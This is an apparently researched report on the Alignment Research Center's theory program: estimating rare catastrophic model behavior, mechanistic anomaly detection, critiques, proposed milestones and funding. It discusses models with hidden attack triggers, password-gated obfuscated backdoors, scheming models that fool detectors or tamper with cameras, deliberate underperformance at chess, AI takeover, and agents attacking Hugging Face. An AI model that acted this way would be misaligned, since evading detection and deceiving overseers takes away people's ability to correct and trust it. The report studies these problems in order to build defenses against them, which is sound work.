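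One reply is that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorize and which to derive, but training makes many small changes that reduce its errors, and it ends up with a useful mixture of the two. An algorithm might build advice the same way, in small steps alongside the training. Matolcsi answers that training rewards performance, and a hidden plan to deceive doesn't affect performance until the model acts on it. The advice would have to include that plan while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance either.

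Christiano responded in 2026 that ARC had changed its plan. ARC used to expect that it would have to leave some facts unexplained, even facts about pure computation, such as a chess queen being worth about nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that training has built into a network, taking facts for granted only when they concern outside data. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he distinguishes this learned structure from the endless unstructured detail in a network's behavior. The advice has to capture all the structure, and the estimator works out more of the detail as it gets more compute.

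ARC would prefer to use the simplest facts about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very little information to state, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that favors simple facts would therefore have to derive the good behavior from simpler ones.

This position is much clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, and Christiano accepts that it makes the agenda look more ambitious. It also means ARC can't blame messy data if it fails on a purely computational task, and ARC has yet to explain even the 432-parameter network. Part of Matolcsi's worry remains. The matching sampling principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts, so advice that omitted a very rare trigger could still satisfy it. Capturing all the learned structure is a stronger requirement, but ARC has not stated it precisely for trained networks.

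Matolcsi also doubts that every mathematical pattern has a simple explanation. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. According to the conjecture, such a table exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and couldn't find one. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

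Christiano draws hope from a long record of successful explanations, and one difficult conjecture doesn't outweigh that record. The conjecture is better evidence against his second bet, that explaining a pattern is not much harder than finding it.

### Probabilities that depend on the world

In his post *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. As in Neyman's three-conditions example, treating the properties as independent could make the estimated probability of catastrophe far too low, because people who write extremely unkind prompts may be more likely to write untrue ones. But this correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the model's weights might not reveal it.

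ARC's usual answer is that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but a model may have no idea how often people will provoke it, so the estimates would help little in predicting ordinary misbehavior. For a scheming model, "what the model knows" could mean its own estimate of how likely it is to see its signal to attack. Extracting that estimate from a model that is trying to hide it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC started with in 2021.

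The 2025 goal replaces this vague standard with a definite one, since anyone can check whether an estimate is as accurate as sampling. But the objection remains, because matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for events as rare as the ones ARC worries about.

Matolcsi objects that a model could use the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number nobody has factored, as a trigger. A partial reply is Neyman's view that the input distributions should include some that nobody can sample from. For example, "two prime numbers whose product is RSA-2048" describes the trigger exactly, even though nobody can write the numbers down. An estimator working from this description might find that the model misbehaves on such an input. Neyman presents this as a requirement for the plan, and ARC has no method that meets it.

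A person or an algorithm also has to come up with the distribution. Matolcsi thinks it would be very hard to describe a realistic set of situations in which a model might misbehave without being able to point to one in which it does. He also worries that if the estimator misses some kinds of catastrophe, training against its estimate could remove only the kinds it detects, so the estimate would fall while the danger from the others remained.

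He is more optimistic about a modest version of the idea, in which developers train a model to lower the estimate without believing that it is the true probability. He thinks research on this with radically simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. Wu's experiments with small classifiers give this some support, since an estimate with a large error still worked well as a training signal on one network. If simple tools provide much of the benefit, the case for ARC's theory depends on situations where those tools fail, such as when a capable model deliberately picks a trigger they can't find. ARC designed its program for these situations, but they are also the hardest to test.

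### A detector that the model can fool

Even a perfect estimate is little help if the model can fool the catastrophe detector. Neyman acknowledges this and outlines a fix:

1. Make the detector robust enough that the model can fool it only by deliberately working out how.
2. Build an explanation of why the detector normally reports no catastrophe.
3. Use the explanation to flag outputs that look safe for a different reason.
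4. Train the model to produce outputs that look safe for the usual reason.

Steps 2 and 3 are mechanistic anomaly detection, which nobody knows how to do. In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Mike Winer writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doesn't think any of his colleagues can either.

Part of the problem is deciding what counts as the usual reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi returns to the AI that guards a diamond and supposes that a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training. The AI builds its own swarm to fight them off, so the diamond is safe, but for a very unusual reason. A detector strict enough to catch camera tampering might flag this defense too. Matolcsi expects that even an unfamiliar drill could cause a false alarm, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish.

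A looser definition has the opposite problem. A scheming model behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later. When it attacks, it is still trying to gain power, so in a sense it is acting for its usual reason.

ARC has also considered an easier version of the problem, in which developers have a slow, trusted model and want to know when a fast, untrusted one would disagree with it. This at least makes it clear what counts as an anomaly. But the two models may work in completely different ways. Matolcsi compares a neural network that plays chess with a program that searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's neurons to steps of the search.

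ARC's most specific proposal relies on camera tampering being fragile. Suppose we can use a predictor to see what the cameras would show if the AI had carried out only half of its actions. If the AI was guarding the diamond honestly, the cameras might show an empty vault, but their footage would be consistent. If it was tampering with the cameras, one might show the diamond while another showed an empty vault. Inconsistent footage would therefore be a warning sign of tampering.

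Matolcsi thinks this test is clever but finds cases where it fails. If a robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras unprotected. The footage is then inconsistent across cameras, and the test flags an honest AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no solution to this. He also didn't see why the test needed ARC's theory. Researchers can already add noise to a model's activations and look for signs of deception, and he thinks such experiments are very promising.

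Christiano suggests instead asking the estimator how likely it is that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimated probability should jump when the model begins a takeover, unless the model can hide the evidence. To address that, one could ask what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but that the approach is "far from bulletproof." Eventually ARC would need to refer to the diamond itself as the cause of what the cameras normally show, and he has only a partial account of how to do that.

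The 2025 reorientation doesn't answer these objections, because ARC has set aside most of its work on anomaly detection. *MAD Agenda*, written by someone outside ARC, proposes mathematical conjectures that researchers could prove or refute, but its author was still defining the problems. Until someone defines them, ARC's plan has no way to deal with a model that can outsmart its detector, however good the estimator becomes.

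### What does "mechanistic" mean?

ARC's current work also depends on the term "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't defined. The matching sampling principle requires the estimator to be mechanistic. Without that requirement, the principle would be trivially true, because plain sampling meets all the other conditions. It needs no advice, takes the permitted time and has exactly the permitted error.

Winer says ARC's informal ban on generalizing from samples still lets an estimator choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest. He emphasizes that the ban applies to every part of the analysis, so an estimator can't get around it by building a complicated object from the network's weights and sampling that instead. He also thinks of a mechanistic method as one that breaks a frightening object into pieces that can't combine to harm you. Looking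 at neurons one at a time wouldn't be enough, because deception would come from how they work together. The pieces must be simple, with no known reason for them to be related.

This settles most cases, but not all. Wu and colleagues evaluate some activation functions at 100 chosen points, and several contest entrants fitted constants to public networks. People could reasonably disagree about whether either is allowed. If a fitted method did well on deep networks, ARC would have to decide whether that result supported the principle.

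Neyman replies that ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. That defense is fair for now, since mathematicians used limits productively for more than a century before defining them precisely. It will be weaker if ARC wants to prove the principle or convince a developer that a particular estimator is safe to rely on.

### Programs that nobody can read

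Winer's cryptographic argument implies that studying a finished network may be hopeless in the worst case. The argument relies on a kind of scrambling that cryptographers call *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Even with every weight, testers could be unable to tell whether a scrambled model attacks when it sees a secret password or never attacks.

ARC's reply is to watch the training, so that whatever the model learns also goes into the advice. Winer describes a model that learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the model used this knowledge in a harmful plan that people couldn't understand, the estimator could use the same knowledge to detect the harm. Winer agrees that this very loosely amounts to training a second model known to be honest. Developers would use the honest model to align the first one, which they would still release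 because it would be more practical to run.

Watching training can provide information that the finished weights don't. Suppose a training process tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is far higher than its structure would suggest. Neyman points out that an algorithm watching the search could identify the network as a fluke. There might be no short proof of this, so the estimator would have to accept the claim without one. He considers that acceptable when developers run both the training and the algorithm that explains it.

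The objection is strongest against a method that must work on every possible network. It isn't evidence that ordinary training scrambles networks this thoroughly, and researchers have found understandable structure in several small networks. But ARC's reply is also incomplete, because it depends on the inductive step, for which ARC has no general rule.

Matolcsi also raises a practical problem, asking what would happen if ARC finished its method and developers were by then only making further adjustments to a network they had trained years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the method unusable, and the developer might have to train a new model from scratch. Work on the explanation would also have to begin while the model was only learning to predict text, long before anyone could ask whether it was protecting a diamond. ARC's newer version of advice helps with this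 second problem because it should support answers to typical questions about the network instead of explaining one chosen behavior.

### Inputs that follow no formula

Developers have examples of the prompts people send to a chatbot, but no formula that describes them. In 2025 Neyman, like Wu, suggested analyzing the main model together with a generative model that produces realistic inputs. Matolcsi thinks this just moves the problem to the generator, because it also learned from real data and someone would have to explain what it had learned.

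Winer proposes sampling the data but not the model, which requires a family of possible distributions to choose from. The family could be simple, such as Gaussians with an unknown mean and covariance, or include everything a certain kind of image generator might produce. Winer says ARC can often beat sampling in cases like these, though ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

The problem becomes harder when a model acts in the world. If it uses a calculator, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that calculators give correct answers. If it searches the web, the explanation has to include something about what the web contains. In 2026, Christiano proposed learning such facts separately, using components trained to predict the environment, and then taking them as given when analyzing the model. Because the model also learned about its environment by reducing prediction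 errors, he thinks training these components should capture at least everything the model could have learned about it. ARC would still have to decide which facts are worth learning.

Some of those facts concern people and other AI systems. Matolcsi says he expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. This is a good explanation, but the same reasoning is dangerous when applied to the AI guarding the diamond, because "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, so they will" is true of both an honest guard and one that tampers with the cameras. Christiano agrees that if the guard builds another AI to do the job, ARC's methods would not guarantee that the new one was aligned.

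Winer's assumption that nothing has optimized the world to fool us is less convincing when much of a model's input comes from other AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* cites the attack and asks whether ARC's plan would work for many agents interacting over long periods. Each agent would receive messages from other agents, which training has also optimized. Treating those messages as ordinary data would bring back the assumption ARC is trying to avoid.

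ARC wants to explain networks in purely computational settings before it deals with real data. Matolcsi noticed during his time there that the hardest questions often got postponed in this way. The order makes sense, since a method that fails on a known distribution is unlikely to work on an unknown one. But success in the computational setting would leave much of this objection unanswered.

### Do heuristic arguments generalize?

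Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in spring 2024, had a more basic objection. Assuming independence and then correcting for known connections works surprisingly often in both number theory and statistics. Vaintrob thought ARC had read too much into this similarity between the fields. In his view, it did not imply that there is a single formal language combining logical proof with statistical estimation. He compared this to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists although no grand theory unites their fields.

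He partly changed his mind in 2025 after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The no-coincidence conjecture gave him an example in which logic and statistics do belong together. A circuit might always output 0 because it searches for a counterexample to a mathematical statement that is true. Or it might output 1 only if a long, random-looking string is all zeros, which is so unlikely that it never happens. The first reason is logical and the second is statistical, so a complete theory of why circuits behave in surprising ways would need both.

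Vaintrob still expects a fully general theory to fail or be impossible to prove, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without a secret key. He also pointed out that assuming independence is a mathematical claim, which someone has to justify separately for each kind of system. He said ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to show that heuristic arguments were a productive field, and advised it to focus on particular systems and run more experiments.

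ARC has since done much of what he recommended. Its result on wide random MLPs concerns a particular system, comes with theorems and experiments, and beats sampling. The result answers his complaint about results well, but it gives less evidence about whether the approach generalizes. ARC used polynomials for half-spaces and cumulants for MLPs, and its MLP method did badly on the deep networks in the first round of the contest. The need for new methods could be normal for a young field or could mean that every kind of network will need its own theory.

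Neyman describes a general solution as a single estimator that, given suitable advice, would work on every program with a fixed time limit. Such an estimator would work on every architecture, because a program can simulate any of them, but nobody has come close to building one.

### Time

Matolcsi compared ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks and another laying the road in New York by discussing how to use explanations that nobody had yet. The reorientation has sped up the work on tiny networks, but that work is still far from reaching large models. The largest trained network for which ARC reports an estimate about as efficient as sampling has 32 parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters is about 30 billion times larger. ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022 and took until 2025 to make it beat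 sampling on random networks.

Christiano thinks that if existing safety methods break down, governments and companies could probably delay dangerous AI by months or years, but that a delay of four years or more is less likely than not. He gives this as a reason to do the theory now, since people will have little attention to spare for it in an emergency.

The main hope for faster progress is AI. AI systems now do substantial mathematics, and ARC's researchers already use them extensively. In the contest, LLMs wrote all the code for 504aldo's successful Phase 2 program. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano advertises for someone to lead the automation of ARC's research.

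That problem was unusually suitable for automation because the contest had a precise goal and an automatic score. An LLM could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. Nobody has a similar score for a definition of "mechanistic," a theory of advice or an account of the usual reason for an output. Christiano himself warns that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may need time to understand and trust even correct results. AI will therefore probably help most with estimators, where ARC has already made the most progress. It will also speed up the development of more capable models, so ARC may not catch up even if its theory work goes faster.

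More researchers could help, but mainly with estimators. Winer says ARC can easily give that work to academics who know a particular kind of system. The problem of real-world data currently requires too much background to hand out this way. Few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on what a model should be aligned to, and Winer doesn't expect ARC to be able to test ideas about that for years.

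If ARC's current approach is wrong, ARC should at least find out sooner than it would have with the agenda Matolcsi knew. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months of his return, or by about the summer of 2027.

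## Which intermediate results would show progress?

ARC's researchers have named several open problems and set one public challenge, but ARC has not published a schedule of milestones. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is now trying to explain purely computational behavior. It would then move on to things that people can easily observe and define, and later to harder cases such as whether a diamond is really in its vault.

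The table arranges the main candidates roughly by difficulty, although nobody knows the true order.

| Milestone | What would count as success | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Random MLPs whose depth grows in step with width | Matching sampling however large the networks get | ARC lists large depth as an open problem |
| Random transformers | Matching sampling with attention included | ARC suggested this as a shorter-term project in 2025 |
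| Random RNNs | Matching sampling on long sequences | ARC has said it is very interested, but gave no date |
| The 432-parameter RNN | Matching sampling on average over altered or retrained copies | ARC's public challenge, with no stated deadline |
| Two-layer MLP with both layers trained | An algorithm that finds good advice while the network trains | ARC lists it as a possible extension |
| Small trained transformer | The same, with attention | ARC has released some models, but set no separate target |
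| Chess network | Predicting win rates with less compute than playing games | Christiano expects ARC's approach to manage it eventually |
| Model of GPT-2's size | Matching sampling on text | None found |
| Planted rare failure, at any size | Estimating the failure's probability and training it away | None found |

### Random networks

One sign of progress would be an algorithm that matches sampling on networks 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons wide, with 32, 64 and 128 layers respectively. The error bound that Wu and colleagues conjecture for cumulant propagation doesn't shrink as these networks grow, because the ratio of depth to width stays at 1/8. Such an algorithm would show that mechanistic estimates can work even when activations are far from Gaussian, though it would show nothing about training.

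The contest can't settle this question because Phase 1 used a ratio of 1/8 but only one network size, and Phase 2 went back to 1/64. A proof that no mechanistic method can succeed would refute the matching sampling principle, but it would require a definition of "mechanistic", which ARC lacks.

Transformers with random weights may be a smaller step. The Alignment Research Center listed them as a shorter-term project in 2025, along with narrow MLPs and convolutional networks. They still require new mathematics, because attention multiplies activations from different positions together, while ReLU acts on one neuron at a time. Success would extend the method to the architecture behind chatbots, but only to untrained versions of it.

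RNNs should be harder than MLPs. Over 32 steps, an RNN with 256 neurons does much the same calculation as a 32-layer MLP, but it uses one table of 65,536 weights 32 times instead of 32 separate tables. Cumulant propagation relies on each layer's weights being independent of the activations they receive. In an RNN, the same weights helped produce those activations, so errors that would cancel in an MLP may add up. The Alignment Research Center says solving random RNNs might be major progress toward the full matching sampling principle, partly because RNNs can in principle carry out any computation. Solving them would still leave open how to find advice about a trained network.

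Wu and colleagues also list random weights that are not independent or not Gaussian as an open problem. Work on this problem would separately test half of ARC's plan to describe trained networks as typical draws from a structured distribution. Researchers could choose such a distribution, draw networks from it and give the estimator a description of the distribution. If the estimator failed even then, an algorithm for finding the description wouldn't help.

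### Small trained networks

AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the "ultimate goal" and as "remarkably hard." In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says explaining the AlgZoo models would be a "huge milestone" for ARC.

A good estimate for the 432-parameter network would show that mechanistic methods can handle more than the simplest trained networks. It would show much less if people had to do the analysis by hand, because ARC needs an algorithm to do it. ARC also suggests a higher standard, since it thinks fully understanding a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

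One commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have met the challenge with a private tool, which gave an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly matching the figure from sampling. The exact match is a reason to doubt the claim, because sampling would need well over 100 billion runs before its answer was likely to agree with the true accuracy to six decimal places. The tool may have sorted the errors in a particular sample instead of predicting how many there would be. Nobody else appears to have checked the claim publicly.

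A two-layer MLP with both layers trained would be a cleaner test of ARC's inductive step. Suppose the network has 100 inputs and the right answer is the product of the signs of three of them. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, and the random starting weights contain no information about which is correct. If training succeeds, the network must come to depend on the right three inputs. An algorithm that tracks the updates should detect this and record which inputs they are, which takes only 18 bits. Researchers would know the three inputs in advance, so they could check whether the algorithm had found them.

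This would give ARC the kind of simple example it lacks. But a two-layer network can contain few features built out of other features, and those are probably a large part of why deep networks are hard to explain.

The milestone is a mechanistic estimate that remains as accurate as sampling throughout training. Training a network on a mechanistic estimate would not be enough to pass this test, because a network can learn from an inaccurate one, as Gabriel Wu's experiments with small classifiers showed. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues trained small models on mechanistic estimates in 2022, in settings such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They started from statistics of the images in each class and propagated means and covariances.

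AlgZoo also includes small trained transformers. Researchers have analyzed other small transformers by hand, well enough to prove bounds on their accuracy. An algorithm that produced competitive estimates for several tasks without analysis by hand would be new. It would show that the method can handle attention and learned structure together, though only for inputs that follow a simple formula.

### A network that plays chess

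A commenter on *Returning to ARC* proposed chess programs as a step between simple networks and language models. Christiano replied that explaining a chess program would probably be as hard as explaining a language model, but would avoid some of the problems with unknown inputs because the rules of chess are known exactly.

Success would mean predicting how often one program beats another from a given position, using less compute than playing the games. If the two programs are evenly matched and we ignore draws, it takes about 2,500 games to estimate the win rate with a typical error of one percentage point. If both programs are neural networks, the estimator needs an explanation of each.

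Christiano also expects a good explanation to help with questions that would be easy for someone who understood the network. For example, if the network sometimes played badly on purpose, its estimated chance of winning should fall in those games. The estimator would never report that the network was "not trying," but developers could see the drop and look for changes that would reverse it. This is close to the safety problem ARC cares about, and researchers can check the answer by playing the games, but it leaves out the difficulty of defining real-world behavior.

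### How large a step is GPT-2?

ARC does not appear to have proposed GPT-2 as a test, but GPT-2 is a useful illustration because it is public and small by current standards. The commenter with the private tool says the tool works on GPT-2, but the comment mainly describes breaking down the model's calculation on particular inputs, which is different from estimating an average over all inputs.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, 287,000 times as many as the 432-parameter network. A trillion-parameter model has about 8,000 times as many as that version. Counted in factors of ten, GPT-2 is therefore more than halfway from the 432-parameter network to a trillion-parameter model.

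The model represents each token with 768 numbers and reads up to 1,024 tokens at once. One layer therefore holds

768 × 1,024 = 786,432 activations,

and a full table of their covariances has

786,432² ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ entries.

A full table of covariances for GPT-2 would take up about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes per entry. In the main test by Wu and colleagues, each layer had 256 activations and 65,536 covariances, about 9.4 million times fewer than in the GPT-2 table. A full table of third-order cumulants for GPT-2 would have about 5 × 10¹⁷ entries.

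Computing with the covariances would be a bigger problem than storing them. Passing them through the model's 12 MLP blocks in the most direct way would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, even without calculating the duplicates. One run of the model on 1,024 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹¹. The same compute would be enough for nearly 800,000 sampled runs, so the estimate would have to be at least as accurate as one from those runs.

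A usable method has to exploit structure. The same weights act at every position, for example, and many pairs of distant tokens may be almost unrelated. But a rule that drops weak connections could also drop an important one, such as the effect of a phrase at the start of a document on what the model writes at the end.

Text inputs are also not Gaussian. Each position holds one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so the possible inputs are discrete, while a Gaussian is continuous. Tokens depend on one another over long distances. For example, an opening parenthesis makes a closing one likely, perhaps dozens of words later.

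Researchers could begin with independently drawn tokens, as ARC did in its early tests on small language models. Success there would show that a method can handle GPT-2's weights, but not that it works on text people write. Success on real text would be the first good evidence that the approach could be useful for practical language models. It would still be little evidence that the approach can detect a planned deception, because GPT-2 is too weak to plan one.

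### A planted failure

Researchers could test ARC's intended use long before their methods scale to GPT-2. One team would train a small network to fail on a secret trigger that appears in one in a billion inputs. A second team, without knowing the trigger, would estimate the probability of failure and train the network to lower that estimate. The first team would then feed in the trigger to find out whether training had removed the failure or only lowered the estimate.

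Ordinary training would be unlikely to remove the failure by luck, because there is about a 90% chance that the trigger never appears in 100 million random examples. Adversarial search should also be unable to find the trigger, since otherwise existing methods would work too.

The finished weights alone might be too scrambled for the second team to analyze, but a full record of training would include the examples that planted the failure. A reasonable compromise is to give the team copies of the weights from many points in training, without the data.

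Success would be the most direct evidence so far that mechanistic training can make a network safer. But a planted failure may be easier to isolate than one that develops naturally, so the test should cover several ways of planting it. The closest existing experiment, the rare-event test by Wu and colleagues, did not involve planting a failure or training one away.

### Theory and engineering

A milestone tests the theory if missing it would count against one of ARC's conjectures. Deep random networks test whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general, and the two-layer network tests whether an algorithm can find advice during training. Running the existing method on wider random networks mostly tests engineering, because the theory already predicts that the method will do better on them. Rewriting the code to turn an advantage in FLOPs into one in running time also mostly tests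 engineering.

504aldo's contest program rearranged its calculation to save compute, which was engineering. It also used a fourth-order shortcut whose unexplained success may point to some missing theory.

If a team failed on GPT-2, it might be hard to tell whether it failed because it ran out of memory or because nobody can find a good explanation of the model. Hardware can't be the reason for failing on a network with 432 parameters, so for now the small networks are better tests of ARC's ideas.

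### What is a fair baseline?

Beating plain sampling is too easy to show progress. In Phase 1 of the contest, skye_nygaard's fixed set of inputs scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling, so a mechanistic method that scored three times better would have lost to it.

Read literally, the matching sampling principle compares an estimator only with plain sampling. But Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match *any* estimation procedure if it has access to the process that selected the weights. Their intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. The Alignment Research Center also said in 2025 that it planned to use its theory to create state-of-the-art estimation algorithms. Tests of either the conjecture or the plan should therefore compare the new method with the best sampling method available.

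The 432-parameter network has no biases, so a tuned sampler could use evenly spread directions, as the contest entries did. It could also oversample lists whose largest numbers are close together, where mistakes are probably most common, and correct for the oversampling. For rare failures, the baseline should include importance sampling and adversarial search, and the score should depend on the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

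Both methods should have the same total compute, including any used to find advice, and the same opportunity to tune their settings on practice networks. The final test should use new networks.

ARC has considered a version in which the estimator must be able to verify its advice. To make verification possible, this version would give the estimator sampling's compute budget multiplied by the number of parameters, which is 432 for the small RNN and about 124 million for GPT-2. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible in practice, and a result that needed so much extra compute would not be a useful match for sampling.

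### Signs of failure

In his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer warns that continued failure to find good toy examples of structure would be a "red flag", but he doesn't set a date for it. The warning is important because ARC can always respond to a bad estimate by looking for a better explanation.

Winer gives the example of estimating whether numbers below 2³⁰ are more likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors. A simple mechanistic estimator assumes that the two are equally common and that each number's result is independent of the others. Winer acknowledges that such an estimator could perform terribly. If it did, ARC would conclude that the numbers had some structure it had missed, and that the right advice would fix the estimate. Mathematics often advances this way, but one failed estimator therefore can't refute the general idea. A long series of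 failures on simple cases would be more realistic evidence against it.

Christiano has given a clearer condition for abandoning a method, which is that it scales worse than training. ARC could measure this on a series of small networks. Suppose explaining a network initially takes as long as training it, but the explanation time grows with the square of the training compute. After ten doublings of that compute, explaining the network would take 1,024 times as long as training it. Such a method could solve the 432-parameter network and still be too slow to use on a large model.

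It would also be a bad sign if each new trained network had to be analyzed by hand, or if the amount of advice grew much faster than the network. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even in well-defined computational settings. He doesn't expect real-world data to be the main obstacle, so small networks with known inputs are a good place to look for an early answer.

His forecast that ARC has a significant chance of discovering its failure by about the summer of 2027 does not include a test to settle this. The obvious candidates are the 432-parameter network and a simple trained network with known structure. If ARC still has no competitive method for either by then, it will have little evidence that its approach can handle training at all.

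## How do researchers and funders judge the program?

People who have worked at ARC disagree widely about whether its ambitious plan will work. Matolcsi puts the chance at about 0%, and Christiano puts it at about 10%. ARC's change of direction after Matolcsi left may explain some of the gap, but the two also differ in how much they expect from unproven ideas. Even people who agree on the odds can disagree about whether the program deserves scarce researchers and money. Funders have published very little about how they make that judgment.

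### Verdicts from researchers

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The estimate combines the 10% chance of reaching ARC's main goals with some smaller benefits. He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were this promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall a lot. For example, if 50 such projects each cut the remaining risk by 2%, it would fall from 20% to about 7%.

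He also offers one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks existing alignment and control methods can probably, in principle, handle AI up to the broadly superhuman level, but that developers may apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. He says technical people should, by default, try to reduce that danger. He would devote most alignment work to building scientific understanding and only "a bit of effort" to fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

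Christiano's career choices are also evidence that he believes in this work. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, he said he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. Five years later he chose ARC again over many other options. But he founded ARC, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He was judging his own team's work and comparing it only with ARC's past. Matolcsi has less reason to favor ARC, but he left before most of the results on random networks.

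The comments on *Returning to ARC* range from enthusiastic to very skeptical. One commenter, who seems to be the person who claims to have solved the 432-parameter network with a private tool, calls ARC's focus on the inside of models the most tractable alignment strategy in the field. Another says the plan sounds like a bet on P = NP and is "pretty confident that this will fail." Christiano replied that the plan might well fail, but that it has little to do with P = NP. If P equaled NP, computers could quickly find any answer they can quickly check. ARC's bet is narrower because it concerns only the patterns that training has already found.

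A commenter writing at greater length questions whether even a complete explanation of a model would reveal whether it is aligned. To know whether an employee did what a manager intended, you would have to know why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken about anything, and whether circumstances had changed. Most of these facts are outside the employee's head. Similarly, the commenter argues, a model's weights can't determine which of its computations serve people's purposes. The commenter accepts, however, that ARC's methods could provide strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system opened files it shouldn't have or took an irreversible action without asking.

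This objection limits what an estimator could achieve on its own. ARC's plan already relies on a separate detector to decide what counts as a catastrophe, but the objection makes the neglect of that detector harder to excuse. Someone who thinks the main difficulty is deciding what people want will give ARC little credit for better estimates.

Other commenters disagree about how promising the rest of the field is. One argues that most alignment work today rewards models in training situations loosely associated with good behavior, and sees no deployed technique with a real chance of scaling. Christiano is more hopeful about these methods. The disagreement affects the case for ARC because its work is a backup plan, which is worth more if existing methods are likely to fail.

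### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument in 2025. On the pragmatic side, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind favored picking concrete safety problems, using whatever method works, and measuring progress on those problems. A method can succeed by this standard even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. The ambitious side wants to understand in detail how networks compute their answers.

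Suppose a simple classifier reads a model's activations and catches 90% of its lies in a realistic test. A pragmatic researcher would call this a success, especially if simpler methods caught fewer. ARC would still want to know why the classifier works and whether it would keep working on a model that had learned to hide its lies. ARC's estimate for the 10-parameter network is a clear success by ARC's standard, but no developer has a use for it.

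ARC released AlgZoo after this debate and aimed it mainly at the ambitious side. It argues that ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should be able to explain a tiny network that does one of them. A pragmatic researcher could accept this argument and conclude that complete understanding is out of reach for now. ARC allows for that reaction, since it hopes AlgZoo will at least help researchers see how large the challenge is.

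ARC doesn't fall clearly on either side. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because its explanations aren't meant for people. It also says it cares more about applications, such as estimating rare events, than about understanding for its own sake, and that partial success could therefore bring practical benefits.

The evidence for such benefits is thin so far, and Gabriel Wu's results with small classifiers were mixed. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC's agenda and traditional ambitious interpretability are both extremely hard, and that he understands why people are trying something more pragmatic.

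### Grants and reasons

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, lists two grants to ARC, totaling about $1.5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors, has supported several other groups that do theoretical work. Its 2026 donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. ARC is not among the recipients in the fund's 2025 or 2026 rounds, though it may not have applied.

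| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | ARC | March 2022 | $265,000 | ARC develops strategies that industry can adopt today and scale to future systems |
| Open Philanthropy | ARC | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years | ARC focuses on techniques that could work in existing systems and scale to future ones |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Dovetail | 2026 | $1,019,000 | None beyond "general support" |
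| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Simplex | 2026 | $647,000 | None beyond "general support" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Timaeus | 2026 | $513,000, plus $316,000 listed separately | None beyond "general support" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Eisenstat Research Program | 2026 | $500,000 | None beyond "general support" |

The grants to ARC are weak evidence of how funders see its current program. Open Philanthropy made both grants before ARC adopted the goal of matching sampling, and general support can pay for anything an organization does. In briefly explaining the grants, Open Philanthropy also emphasized techniques that developers could adopt in existing systems, and ARC's work on toy models hasn't yet produced any.

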